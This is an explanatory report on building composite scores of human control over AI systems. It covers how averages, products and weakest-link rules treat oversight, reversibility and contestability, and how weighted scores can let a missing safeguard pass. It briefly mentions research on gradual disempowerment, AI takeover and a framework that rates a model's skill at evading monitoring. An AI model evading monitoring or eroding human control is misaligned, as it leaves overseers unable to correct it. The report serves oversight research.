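# Combining ratings of human control over AI into one score: averages, products and weakest-link rules

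## Rating human control of an AI system and combining the ratings

Human control of an AI system means that people can see what the system does, stop it, undo its effects and correct its decisions. Evaluators can't measure this control directly, so they rate each property separately. Some then combine the ratings into a single number, called a composite score. Each property that enters the score is a component, and the formula that combines the component ratings is the aggregation rule. This rule determines whether one failed safeguard shows in the composite score.

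People want a single score for different reasons. A board whose company runs forty AI systems wants to know which to look at first. A regulator wants a line between pass and fail. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) drafts treaty language under which a state could escape responsibility for harm done by its autonomous cyber weapon only if, among other things, the weapon's control score exceeded a threshold at deployment. Such a clause needs a single score to compare with the threshold. Researchers mostly want to follow a trend. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite index of how power shifts among the groups that build, use and live with AI, and cites the Human Development Index as a case where one easily read figure changed what policymakers argued about.

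The same paper repeats a warning from the 2008 handbook on composite indicators by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that a badly built index can mislead people and hide failures. Weighting and aggregation together are one of the handbook's ten steps for building an index.

### Three components of control

Control is hard to rate. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. They treat it as a matter of degree, and as relative: in the same situation, one group can be in control while another is not. The people who run an AI system are rarely the people it makes decisions about, so the three components below cover both groups. Each component is rated from 0 (the ability is absent) to 1 (it is fully present), and the numbers given for the cases are illustrative.

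**Oversight capacity** is the ability of responsible people to see what an AI system is doing, understand it and intervene. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent issue refunds. If trained staff follow a live log, know why the agent approves a claim and can stop it mid-task, a rating of 0.9 seems fair. If they click through a consent screen in the morning and see nothing more until evening, the rating should be near 0.1. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rejects the consent screen for this reason. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk system. For an agent, this means someone must be able to revoke its permissions mid-task, and there must be a point at which someone can block an action.

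A high rating requires evidence that human oversight works, not just a person in the loop. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, credits human oversight only after evaluators plant errors and measure how many the reviewers catch at a realistic workload. If the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action, the framework marks the claim of oversight as refuted. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that writers often conflate "oversight" and "control", and that this undermines attempts to evaluate either. In this report, oversight capacity includes the power to intervene, and control refers to all three components together.

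**Reversibility** is how far people can undo the system's actions or the decision to deploy it. For actions, *R-BED* provides a usable scale with four levels: no external effect, automatically reversible, reversible only with effort or some kind of remedy, and irreversible. An agent that edits documents in a folder with full version history rates near the top, since anyone can restore an earlier version, while one that wires money abroad or deletes the only copy of a record rates near the bottom.

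The rating depends largely on what one is trying to undo. Nayak and colleagues discuss a large recommender system, such as one that ranks posts for a social network. Its operator can roll back a ranking change across the platform within minutes, but nobody can undo users' exposure to the posts, because they see them almost as soon as the system ranks them. A tax office might be able to switch off its software easily and still deserve a 0.2 for its ability to reverse the decision to deploy it, if it has let go everyone who could assess a return by hand.

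**Contestability** is how far affected people can challenge the system's decisions and get them changed. In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an employer that screens job applicants with AI has a human review every rejection, tells candidates about the AI, explains the key factors and offers a clear path to reconsideration. That system might rate 0.9. A system rates 0 if rejected applicants get only a form letter that doesn't mention the AI and gives them nobody to contact. Most real systems fall in between, and some are closer to 0 than they look. Mushkani (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, gives no credit for a complaints channel that is indistinguishable from ordinary customer support, with no response times and no path to appeal. The rating also depends on records, because an appeal can't work if nobody can reconstruct what the system did.

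Stanford HAI puts human oversight and contestability into a single dimension. They are better rated separately, because different people exercise them. The bank's staff can have excellent oversight of the refund agent while customers have no way to dispute a refused refund.

### Three systems with the same average

Three invented systems show what is at stake. An evaluator has rated each on the three components:

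| | Oversight capacity | Reversibility | Contestability | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| System C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

System A is hypothetical software that decides who receives a welfare payment. Officials can watch it closely, stop it at will and restore almost any payment it has cut off. Claimants cannot challenge a decision, so a mistake stands unless officials notice it. System B is mediocre throughout. Its officials catch some errors and can repair some of the damage, and its appeals process is slow but does change decisions. System C has strong oversight, fair reversibility and an appeals process that rarely helps claimants.

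These situations are very different for a claimant, but the average is 0.6 in each. Compensation occurs when a high rating on one component makes up for a low rating on another, as the two high ratings do for the zero in System A. An evaluator who reports only the 0.6 doesn't tell the board that the appeals process is missing. But an evaluator who fails System A outright is claiming that no amount of oversight and reversibility can make up for a lack of contestability, and that claim needs to be justified.

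Aggregation rules come in three main families. Averaging rules add the ratings, with or without weights, so strong components offset weak ones. Multiplying rules take the product of the ratings or a root of it, so a weak component pulls the whole score down and a zero makes it zero. Weakest-link rules set the composite score equal to the lowest component rating. Systems A, B and C are a fair test of which family suits human control.

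### Who has asked for such a measure

Much of the demand for rating human control comes from people who worry about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues described this idea in 2025: humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover. According to Chin and colleagues, the remedies Kulveit and colleagues proposed include estimating how far disempowerment has gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities, including finding the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. It also suggests long-running studies that might detect the loss of influence before the worst effects arrive.

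RAND, an American policy research organisation, has gone furthest towards a formal measure. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking this erosion. They borrow from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers whose agreement settles the outcome. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest are and who belongs to them.

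For example, in a credit committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members are enough, which gives ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If two of the five votes go to AI systems, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one consists entirely of humans; six contain one AI and three contain two. The composition of the coalitions makes this change clear, whereas the committee's size and voting rule stay the same and a count of its members' meetings or signatures would reveal little. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to benchmark their reversibility, by checking whether they still have the expertise and institutional knowledge to put humans back in charge.

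In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that evaluators have had no way to assess what a newly released AI model does to human agency, and that the team is developing "agency audits" to fill the gap. So far the team offers a model and a set of metrics, but not yet a practical instrument. Boudreaux would watch trends such as how often humans override an AI recommendation and how long they have to decide.

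The AI researcher David Krueger is more doubtful about what figures like these can show. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, Krueger points out that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone has AI write all their code, programmers may have lost control, or they may just be getting more done. Krueger would add other evidence, such as interviews with the people concerned, and would test for rubber-stamping by sending human overseers cases that they ought to flag. This is similar to the planted-error test in *R-BED*. Both test the overseer, whereas adoption figures only count use of the tool.

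Krueger also lists people's own reports of feeling disempowered, but these can mislead if they are collected too early. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants for exchanges that could disempower the user. Anthropic, which calls the work a first step towards measurement, reports that users tend to view such exchanges favourably at the time but rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them. A survey taken before then could miss the problem.

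### Whether an index of human control exists

As of December 2026, there appears to be no established index of human control over AI systems, meaning a score that an organisation regularly computes by a published method for systems in use. Stanford HAI added human oversight and contestability to its list of responsible-AI dimensions in its 2026 report, but concedes in the same chapter that there is little data for mapping AI systems to those dimensions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that society's capacity to control AI has no agreed scalar measure. They place human agency on an interval from 0 to 1 only to indicate which end is which, not as a calibrated scale.

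The score by Nayak and colleagues comes closest to a control score. It combines five ratings from 0 to 1: how well the deploying state understands the system, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. Its strength is that the ratings have written anchors. For override, 0 means that no way to abort exists, 0.5 that the abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable in operation, and 1 that a designated operator can abort at any time. Nayak and colleagues applied the score to eleven documented cyber operations and one hypothetical system, but they chose the weights and threshold parameters for illustration and did not fit them to data. None of the five ratings covers whether the people harmed can challenge anything, so the score omits contestability, the component on which System A fails.

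Other instruments measure related things. Mushkani scores AI producers on how far affected people can shape what the producers build. In pilot results, OpenAI came first with 0.32 out of 1, based on evidence for only about 40 per cent of the indicators. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) rates countries on whether governance measures exist, and does not directly assess whether those measures work. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) produces a single number, but bases it on the model's behaviour, such as its skill at evading monitoring, and not on what the humans around it can do. *The AI Power Disparity Index* is so far a concept, with the indicators left for experts to settle. *R-BED*'s eight metrics of agent behaviour are deliberately not combined into a score.

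### Democracy indices as the nearest precedent

Political scientists have faced this problem for decades. Polity, Freedom House and V-Dem (short for Varieties of Democracy) are long-running projects that rate how democratic or free countries are. Because democracy can't be observed directly, experts or trained coders rate separate institutions and practices, such as elections, limits on the executive and freedom of expression, and each project combines ratings into summary figures with its own formula. These figures let researchers track a decline that happens in small steps, even if no single step looks decisive at the time. According to *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, V-Dem and related data showed 45 countries becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 becoming more democratic. *The AI Power Disparity Index* cites V-Dem as a model because it can track gradual decline. A government that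 keeps holding elections while it brings the courts under its control is a real-world System A, and the projects have had to decide how much the elections should still count. The comparison is imperfect because these projects rate whole countries, usually a year at a time, while an AI system can change overnight with a software update.

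## Whether one safeguard can stand in for another

Before choosing an aggregation rule, an evaluator has to decide whether human control of an AI system can survive the loss of a component. No formula can settle this, because the answer depends on what human control means. Similarly, people have to decide what democracy means before they can say how much elections still count once a government controls the courts.

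### Two structures for a concept

Political scientists have argued for half a century about whether to define a concept before measuring it. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, complained that colleagues were counting and ranking things they had never properly defined. He argued that concept formation "stands prior to quantification" because nobody can measure how much of something a case has without first deciding what that thing is. For Sartori, a term applies only to cases that have all of its defining characteristics, so a case that lacks one does not qualify, however much it has of the others.

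Goertz and Mahoney (2004) write this structure as a logical AND in *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*. If free elections, civil liberties and broad suffrage define democracy, each is necessary for a country to be a democracy. Goertz adds in *Exercises* (2022), a collection of teaching exercises, that Sartori wrote about minimum requirements but never explicitly claimed that meeting them all is enough. So an evaluator can hold that control requires contestability and still doubt that three good ratings prove control.

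The alternative goes back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared some concepts to families. Family members may share a nose or a way of walking, but no single trait is common to all of them. In a family resemblance structure, a case qualifies if it has enough of the listed attributes, so one attribute can replace another. Goertz and Mahoney express this as a rule that m of n attributes must be present.

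Systems A, B and C come out differently under the two structures. Suppose, for illustration, that a component counts as present at a rating of 0.5 or more:

| | All three components required | Any two components enough | Any two enough, graded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (0.9, 0.9, 0.0) | fails | passes | 0.9 |
| System B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | passes | passes | 0.9 |
| System C (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | fails | passes | 0.9 |

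The last column follows Goertz and Mahoney's formula for attributes that come in degrees. If two attributes are enough, the evaluator halves every rating, adds the halves and caps the result at 1. System A gets 0.45 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.9. Systems B and C also get 0.9, because all three systems' ratings sum to 1.8 and the formula halves that sum. Adding up ratings therefore treats the components as substitutes, even if the evaluator didn't intend it.

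Control can come in degrees whether or not each of its components is necessary. If each is necessary, control can still rise and fall smoothly, but it vanishes when any one component does. The political scientist Robert Jackman argued against Sartori in 1985 that an either-or definition doesn't suit a concept that comes in degrees, such as national wealth. Mair (2008), in *Concepts and concept formation*, replies that Jackman confuses the concept with its measurement: wealth can take any value from zero upwards, but measuring it is pointless without knowing what it is. That seems right, though it doesn't show that the definition has to consist of necessary conditions.

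### Matching the formula to the structure

Goertz criticizes researchers whose formulas contradict their own definitions. One exercise concerns V-Dem, whose researchers call elections the sine qua non of democracy but use plus signs in their diagram to join elections to the other principles. Goertz answers that if elections are necessary, the diagram should use multiplication signs, so that a country without real elections scores zero instead of still collecting points for everything else.

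In a study of United Nations peacekeeping, Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis wrote that mild hostility, local capacity and international commitment can substitute for one another, and then multiplied local capacity by international capabilities. These choices are partly consistent, because a product allows some compensation. For example, 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6 both equal 0.36. But if local capacity is zero, the product is zero no matter how much international help there is.

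Researchers often don't say which structure they have in mind. Goertz advises looking at how they code cases. Melvin Small and David Singer define civil war by three features: military action inside the country, active participation by the national government and effective resistance by both sides. If coders drop any conflict that lacks one of these features, every feature is necessary in practice. The same check works on AI evaluations. An evaluator who would refuse to approve any system without a way to stop it is treating that safeguard as necessary, even if their spreadsheet averages the ratings.

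Sometimes a sum is the right choice. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie count how many of four kinds of power sharing (political, territorial, military and economic) a peace settlement contains. They do this partly because each kind offers some protection if the parties fail to carry out another.

A single score may also need both kinds of formula. Goertz (2020), in *Social Science Concepts and Measurement*, points out that the attributes in a definition should be complete and should not overlap, but that overlap is good among the indicators of one attribute, because several imperfect measures of the same thing back each other up. An evaluator can reasonably average six monthly tests of whether staff notice planted errors, but that doesn't justify averaging oversight capacity with contestability.

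Goertz's *Social science concepts* (2006) includes a chapter, written with William F. Dixon, on substitutability and weakest-link measures. Research on whether democracies fight each other shows why the two topics belong together. Researchers often give a pair of states the score of its less democratic member because they think one state's restraint can't stop the other from attacking. If one state's restraint were enough to keep the peace, the higher score would be the better choice.

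Civilian control of the military is probably the concept in Goertz's exercises closest to human control of AI. The researcher Beliakova gives it three attributes: the military obeys civilian authorities, civilians dominate policy-making, and the military does not compete for political power. Goertz leaves students to work out how these combine. It would be odd to describe an army as two-thirds under civilian control if it carries out every order while its generals plan a coup.

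### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions, so each condition is necessary.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button. With software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem. A stop button that doesn't work is a pseudo-option and gives the overseer no causal power. Halting a whole production line is still a real option, even if it is unattractive.

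**Epistemic access** means that the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose how to counter it, though they may be unsure about many other things.

**Self-control** means the overseer can decide on an action and follow through. An overseer can lose it through severe lack of sleep, or because watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

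**Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer who deliberately overrides an admissions system when it ranks people of colour highly. This person may have plenty of power, knowledge and self-control but lacks fitting intentions.

An overseer without causal power can only watch, however well informed, unless someone else on the team has that power. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that overseers may delegate the intervention to others. For example, a night-shift analyst may be unable to stop a system but always able to reach an engineer who will. The team then meets the condition of causal power, although the analyst alone does not.

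Automation does not fully replace epistemic access. A spending limit can halt a trading agent without anyone understanding what went wrong, but no overseer acts in that case, and somebody had to know enough to set a sensible limit. An overseer who pressed the stop button at random would also prevent some harm, but only by luck.

A reflex is the hard case for the self-control condition, as when someone sees a robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button before thinking. Sterz and colleagues count this as a real decision made in a split second, but offer a looser wording of the condition for readers who disagree.

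Fitting intentions are the easiest to doubt. An overseer who cares nothing for the applicants might still catch errors for fear of losing the job. Sterz and colleagues could answer that this fear produces an intention to do the job properly. That is true only if the incentive encourages good oversight, and they describe a case where it doesn't. Overseers who have to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they think they can't explain their objection. Tedious work may also weaken good intentions. Faas and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

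So all four conditions look necessary, at least for a team. But all four concern oversight capacity, which leaves open whether control also needs reversibility or contestability. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call overseers effective if they are effective enough for the context, and do not try to say how much is enough.

### The list in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also contains a list, but a looser one. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The fourth paragraph names five things that overseers must be able to do:

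- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

They must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the version that the European Parliament approved in March 2024, take this to mean that not every high-risk system needs every measure in full. They match the items on understanding and interpretation to epistemic access, and those on overriding and stopping to causal power and self-control. The Act has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, since the law regulates conduct, although its heavy fines give people a reason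 to comply. They also find the list unsystematic. For example, it mentions the system's output but not its input, which an overseer may need to understand just as well.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original timetable, Article 14 would apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covered. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

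The proportionality clause allows an ability to be left out when a system doesn't need it, but it doesn't allow one ability to compensate for another. A stop button adds little to software that marks exams overnight if no mark counts until a teacher confirms it, while software that manages road traffic can hardly do without one. Better interpretation of the output doesn't make up for a missing stop button in either case. The first paragraph has no proportionality clause. Sterz and colleagues read it as setting a minimum level of effectiveness for oversight, so the Act's list of abilities is in effect flexible but subject to a fixed requirement.

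### What reversibility and contestability can replace

There is also a good case for substitution. Nobody needs to approve each move of an AI agent that sorts a company's email into folders. If the agent misfiles a message, someone can move it back, and approving every move in advance would take hours for almost no benefit. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer needs causal power, but they count undoing what a system has done, as well as stopping it, among the ways to have that power.

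An error can't be undone unless somebody notices it. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who checks every action beforehand and catches 90 per cent of the errors lets 2 through. If nobody checks beforehand but staff later find and undo 90 per cent of the errors, 2 also remain, along with any harm the other 18 did before they were undone. If staff find only 10 per cent, 18 errors stand, even though every action was reversible. Reversibility can therefore replace approval in advance, but not the part of oversight capacity that consists of seeing what the system does.

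Goertz and Mahoney have a formula for combining necessary and substitutable attributes, in which one attribute is necessary and either of two others completes it. Under this formula, people control an action if they notice the problem and can either block the action or undo it. Splitting oversight capacity into noticing and blocking makes the disagreement about substitution much smaller, because few people would argue that an undo button helps when nobody knows there is anything to undo.

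Contestability can help detect errors, since a claimant whose welfare payment stops will usually know about it before any official does. But complaints give a skewed picture of a system's errors. People rarely appeal against an overpayment, and someone who never learns that an AI rejected them has little reason to suspect a fault in it. Appeals also take time. They can correct a decision about one person's benefits, but they cannot stop an agent from deleting the only copy of a database in two seconds, and any compensation the owner later wins will not restore the data.

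System A, the welfare software, has no appeals process. Suppose its officials find and correct 900 of every 1,000 wrong decisions. An appeals process that corrected half of the remaining 100 would bring the total to 950, but officials could reach the same total by checking more carefully. If control only means that few errors stand, the two improvements are interchangeable. But only an appeals process lets claimants challenge a decision themselves instead of hoping that an official looks at their case. If control includes this power, better oversight cannot replace contestability.

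### Series, parallel and shared causes

Reliability engineers draw the same distinction with probabilities. In a series system, every part has to work, so engineers multiply the parts' probabilities of working. If an overseer meets each of the four conditions on 90 per cent of occasions, and the lapses are independent, all four hold on only about 66 per cent of occasions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

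A parallel system needs only one working part, so the probabilities of failure multiply. Goertz and Mahoney mention the American nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air. The United States could still strike back if an attacker destroyed one or two of them. Two independent barriers that each miss 10 per cent of faults together miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. A third such barrier would reduce this to 0.1 per cent. A control rating of 0.9 is not a probability, so evaluators can't simply put ratings into the same formulas.

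Safeguards are not independent if a single event can disable several of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The overview of helpful and harmful factors by Sterz and colleagues includes two plausible causes, exhaustion and automation bias, each of which can undermine epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They also discuss anchoring, where a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to agree with it. A second judge who sees the same score first is a much weaker check than one who reads the case without it.

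The beta-factor model is a simple way to put numbers on this. It splits each barrier's failures into two groups. A share β (beta) comes from a cause that disables all the barriers together, and the remaining 1 − β is independent. If each barrier misses a fraction q of faults, two barriers together miss approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q at 10 per cent, the results are as follows:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Faults that both barriers miss |
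|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | about 5% |
| 0.8 | 8.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Even a small shared cause nearly doubles the share of faults that both barriers miss. At a β of 0.8, the second barrier loses most of its benefit. Adding more barriers of the same kind doesn't help much, because the combined miss rate can't fall below βq. With β at 0.1, a hundred barriers would still miss 1 per cent of faults.

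This matters for Article 14(5), which requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. If both look at the same blurred photograph beside the same confident match, β could be high. An evaluator could estimate β by planting errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 planted errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same errors. If both miss 50 of the same errors, β is close to one half.

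Components of control can also fail for the same reason. Staff use the system's log to monitor its actions, engineers use the log to restore an earlier state, and appeals officers use it to reconstruct a decision. If the log is missing or false, all three tasks may fail together. An evaluator who counts reversibility as a backup for oversight should check that the two don't depend on the same records.

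In a series system, shared causes have the opposite effect. If the overseer's four conditions all lapse at the same times, such as afternoons when the overseer is exhausted, all four hold on up to 90 per cent of occasions. Multiplying the probabilities would give only 66 per cent and so underrate the overseer.

### Setting one component to zero

An evaluator can test whether other components can compensate for a missing one by imagining a system where that component is 0 and the others are 1, then asking whether people control the system. If they don't, the component is necessary, and the aggregation rule has to let its absence determine the result. If they do, a rule that allows compensation is defensible. If they have only partial control, the component probably combines several abilities, as oversight capacity combines noticing and blocking, and the evaluator should separate them and repeat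 the test. Each answer applies only to a particular kind of system and harm, so the evaluator has to specify both.

Nobody can undo a demolition, but most people would say that humans control a demolition robot if a competent engineer has to approve every step and can halt the machine at once. Reversibility is not necessary for this robot, but oversight capacity is, because neither an appeal nor an undo button helps after the robot has knocked down the wrong wall.

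If the welfare software scores 0 on oversight capacity, claimants can still appeal and the office can still restore payments. Appeals would reveal wrongly stopped payments one at a time, but overpayments would continue unnoticed, so control would be partial at best. A score of 0 on contestability gives an extreme version of System A. Even if oversight capacity and reversibility both score 1, an official could review a wrong decision and believe it was right, and the claimant who knew better would have no way to get it changed.

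## Weighted averages and the failures they hide

Most composite scores are weighted averages, as Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli note in *Ratings and rankings* (2011). To calculate a weighted arithmetic mean, the evaluator multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the ratings, from 0 to 1, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, which sum to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average, which is 0.6 for Systems A, B and C. Unequal weights separate the three systems, but the order depends on which weights the evaluator picks:

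| Weights for oversight, reversibility and contestability | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The welfare software whose decisions nobody can appeal ranks first when oversight carries most of the weight and last when contestability does.

### Weights as exchange rates

People usually choose weights by asking how important each component is. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that the weights in an average can't represent importance. When one rating falls slightly, the score falls by that amount times the rating's weight. To keep the score level, another rating has to rise by the size of the fall times the first rating's weight divided by its own. The weights therefore determine how much of one component makes up for a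 loss in another. If oversight has a weight of 0.5 and contestability 0.25, a drop of 0.1 in oversight lowers the score by 0.05, and contestability has to rise by 0.2 to restore it.

This exchange rate is the same at every level. If contestability falls from 0.2 to 0, claimants lose their last chance of an appeal, yet the score drops by the same amount as when an excellent appeals process falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Munda and Nardo point out that in an averaged sustainability index, economic growth can make up for any amount of environmental destruction, and clean air can make up for lost drinking water.

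Unlike importance, exchange rates also depend on the units of measurement. Munda and Nardo imagine an index in which €100 million of extra GDP makes up for losing one percentage point of protected species. If the builder switches to GDP per person, the same trade-off might be €100 per person, and the weight on GDP has to change enormously even though GDP matters no more or less than before. Ratings from 0 to 1 have the same problem. Suppose an evaluator used to rate contestability 0.5 for human review on request and 1.0 for an independent appeals body, but now gives human review 1.0. Improvements up to human review now move the rating twice as far, so contestability needs half its former weight relative to the other components to keep the same trade-offs.

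According to Munda and Nardo, the only way to get weights that fit an average is to ask people which trades they would accept. Suppose an evaluator thinks people control a system equally well if its oversight falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while its contestability rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Oversight then needs twice the weight of contestability. If the evaluator would also trade reversibility for contestability one for one, the weights are 0.5 for oversight and 0.25 each for contestability and reversibility. But if the evaluator thinks no gain in oversight would make up for losing contestability altogether, no set of weights expresses their view, and they shouldn't use an average.

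*A multiple criteria approach for constructing a pandemic impact assessment composite indicator* (2021) describes how experts set the weights for a Covid-19 index for Portugal. The researchers explained substitution rates to the experts and had them put blank cards between the criteria to show how far apart the weights should be. The experts settled on a ratio of two to one between the largest and smallest of the five weights only after a long discussion and several attempts.

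For evaluators who want weights to express importance, Munda and Nardo recommend comparing cases in pairs. In the simplest version, each component counts as one or more votes, depending on its weight, for whichever case does better on it, by any margin. A large lead on one component then can't make up for a weakness on another. But this wouldn't help the claimants in System A. With equal weights, System A beats System B on oversight and reversibility and loses on contestability, so it wins by two votes to one, even if its loss on contestability is total.

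A component's weight is also a poor guide to how strongly it affects a ranking. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If publication ratings have a variance of 7 and the others have a variance of 1, publications account for about 78 per cent of the variation in the total, and teaching and administration for about 11 per cent each. The dean can rescale the ratings to vary equally. But if people who teach well also tend to do well at administration, with a correlation of 0.7, teaching is still almost three times as influential as publications by the same measure. Paruolo and colleagues studied six real indices and found that, because of correlations, often no set of weights could give the components the influence the builders wanted.

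For AI systems, contestability could therefore have a third of the weight and hardly affect the ranking, because almost every system scores poorly on it. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic method that makes each indicator's share of the variation match its stated weight. That would help the dean, but an evaluator would still have to decide whether one safeguard can make up for another.

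### When a system passes with a zero

Suppose an evaluator passes every system that scores at least t. A component rated 0 adds nothing to the score, so even with perfect ratings elsewhere the total can't exceed 1 minus that component's weight. A system can therefore pass without the component exactly when

weight ≤ 1 − t.

With a pass mark of 0.8, a system can entirely lack any component that has a weight of 0.2 or less. If the weights are equal, the number of components decides:

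| Number of components | Best total with one at zero | Best total with two at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Adding components therefore makes it easier to hide a failure, even though a longer list looks more thorough. Suppose someone adds seven easy items, such as a published AI policy and a named contact person, to System A's three ratings, and the system gets 1.0 on each new item. Its average rises from 0.6 to 0.88, but claimants still can't appeal.

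A low rating can hide in the same way as a zero. If everything else is perfect, the lowest rating with which a system can pass is

1 − (1 − t) / weight.

If the lowest passing rating for a component is zero or below, a system can pass without that component. With three equal weights and a pass mark of 0.7, a component can be rated as low as 0.1 if the other two are rated 1. Raising the pass mark to 0.7 excludes a zero, but it still passes a system whose appeals process barely exists and fails System B, where all three safeguards work moderately well. To guarantee at least 0.5 on each of three components, the evaluator would need a pass mark of about 0.83. With ten components, the pass mark would have to be 0.95, which few real systems would reach.

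### The Meaningful Human Control model

Nayak and colleagues call their score for autonomous cyber weapons the Meaningful Human Control model, after a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. It is a weighted average of their five ratings:

score = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit

The threshold is the score of an imaginary system that only just meets two principles of the law of war. Proportionality forbids attacks whose harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and distinction requires attackers to tell civilian targets from military ones. In the main case, this system scores 0.93 on Override and 0.85 on everything else, which puts the threshold at 0.875. The 0.85 is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. When the targets are certain to be civilian, the 0.85 becomes 1 and the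 threshold rises to 0.98.

The formula for the lowest passing rating shows how far each component can fall at a threshold of 0.875:

| Component | Weight | Borderline system | Rating needed if the others are perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | 0.85 | above 0.50 |
| Predict | 0.25 | 0.85 | above 0.50 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0.93 | above 0.58 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.85 | none |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0.85 | none |

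Nayak and colleagues point out one of these gaps themselves. A system with 0.60 on Override and perfect ratings elsewhere scores 0.88 and passes. That Override rating is only a little above the 0.5 they give an abort channel that may be unavailable when needed.

The two smallest weights allow worse failures to pass. A system with no audit trail and perfect ratings elsewhere scores 0.90 and also passes, although nobody could reconstruct afterwards what it had done. A system that scores 0 on Time and perfectly elsewhere gets the same result. A 0 on Time means that an action becomes irreversible at the same moment as the deploying state can observe it. An operator whose abort button works throughout the operation may still be unable to prevent any harmful action once it becomes visible. The average nevertheless adds the full 0.30 for an override that has lost most of its value.

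Nayak and colleagues nevertheless write that "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total", because the total always lies between the lowest and highest ratings and never falls when a rating rises. Both statements are true, but neither property prevents a high rating from compensating for a low one. The system without an audit trail has a total of 0.90, which lies between its lowest and highest ratings, 0 and 1. And although lowering one rating can't raise the total by itself, a trade changes two ratings at once. If a state deletes its logs, so that Audit falls from 0.5 to 0, its total drops by 0.05. If it also improves Override from 0.6 to 0.8, it gains 0.06, so its total ends up 0.01 higher than before.

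Their remedy is to check every dimension separately against the borderline system, in addition to the total. This works: the systems with a weak override, no audit trail or no time to intervene would all fail. It also makes the total redundant for deciding who passes, because any system that matches the borderline system on all five ratings automatically reaches its weighted total. (Separate minimum standards of this kind have problems of their own, which come up with must-pass thresholds.)

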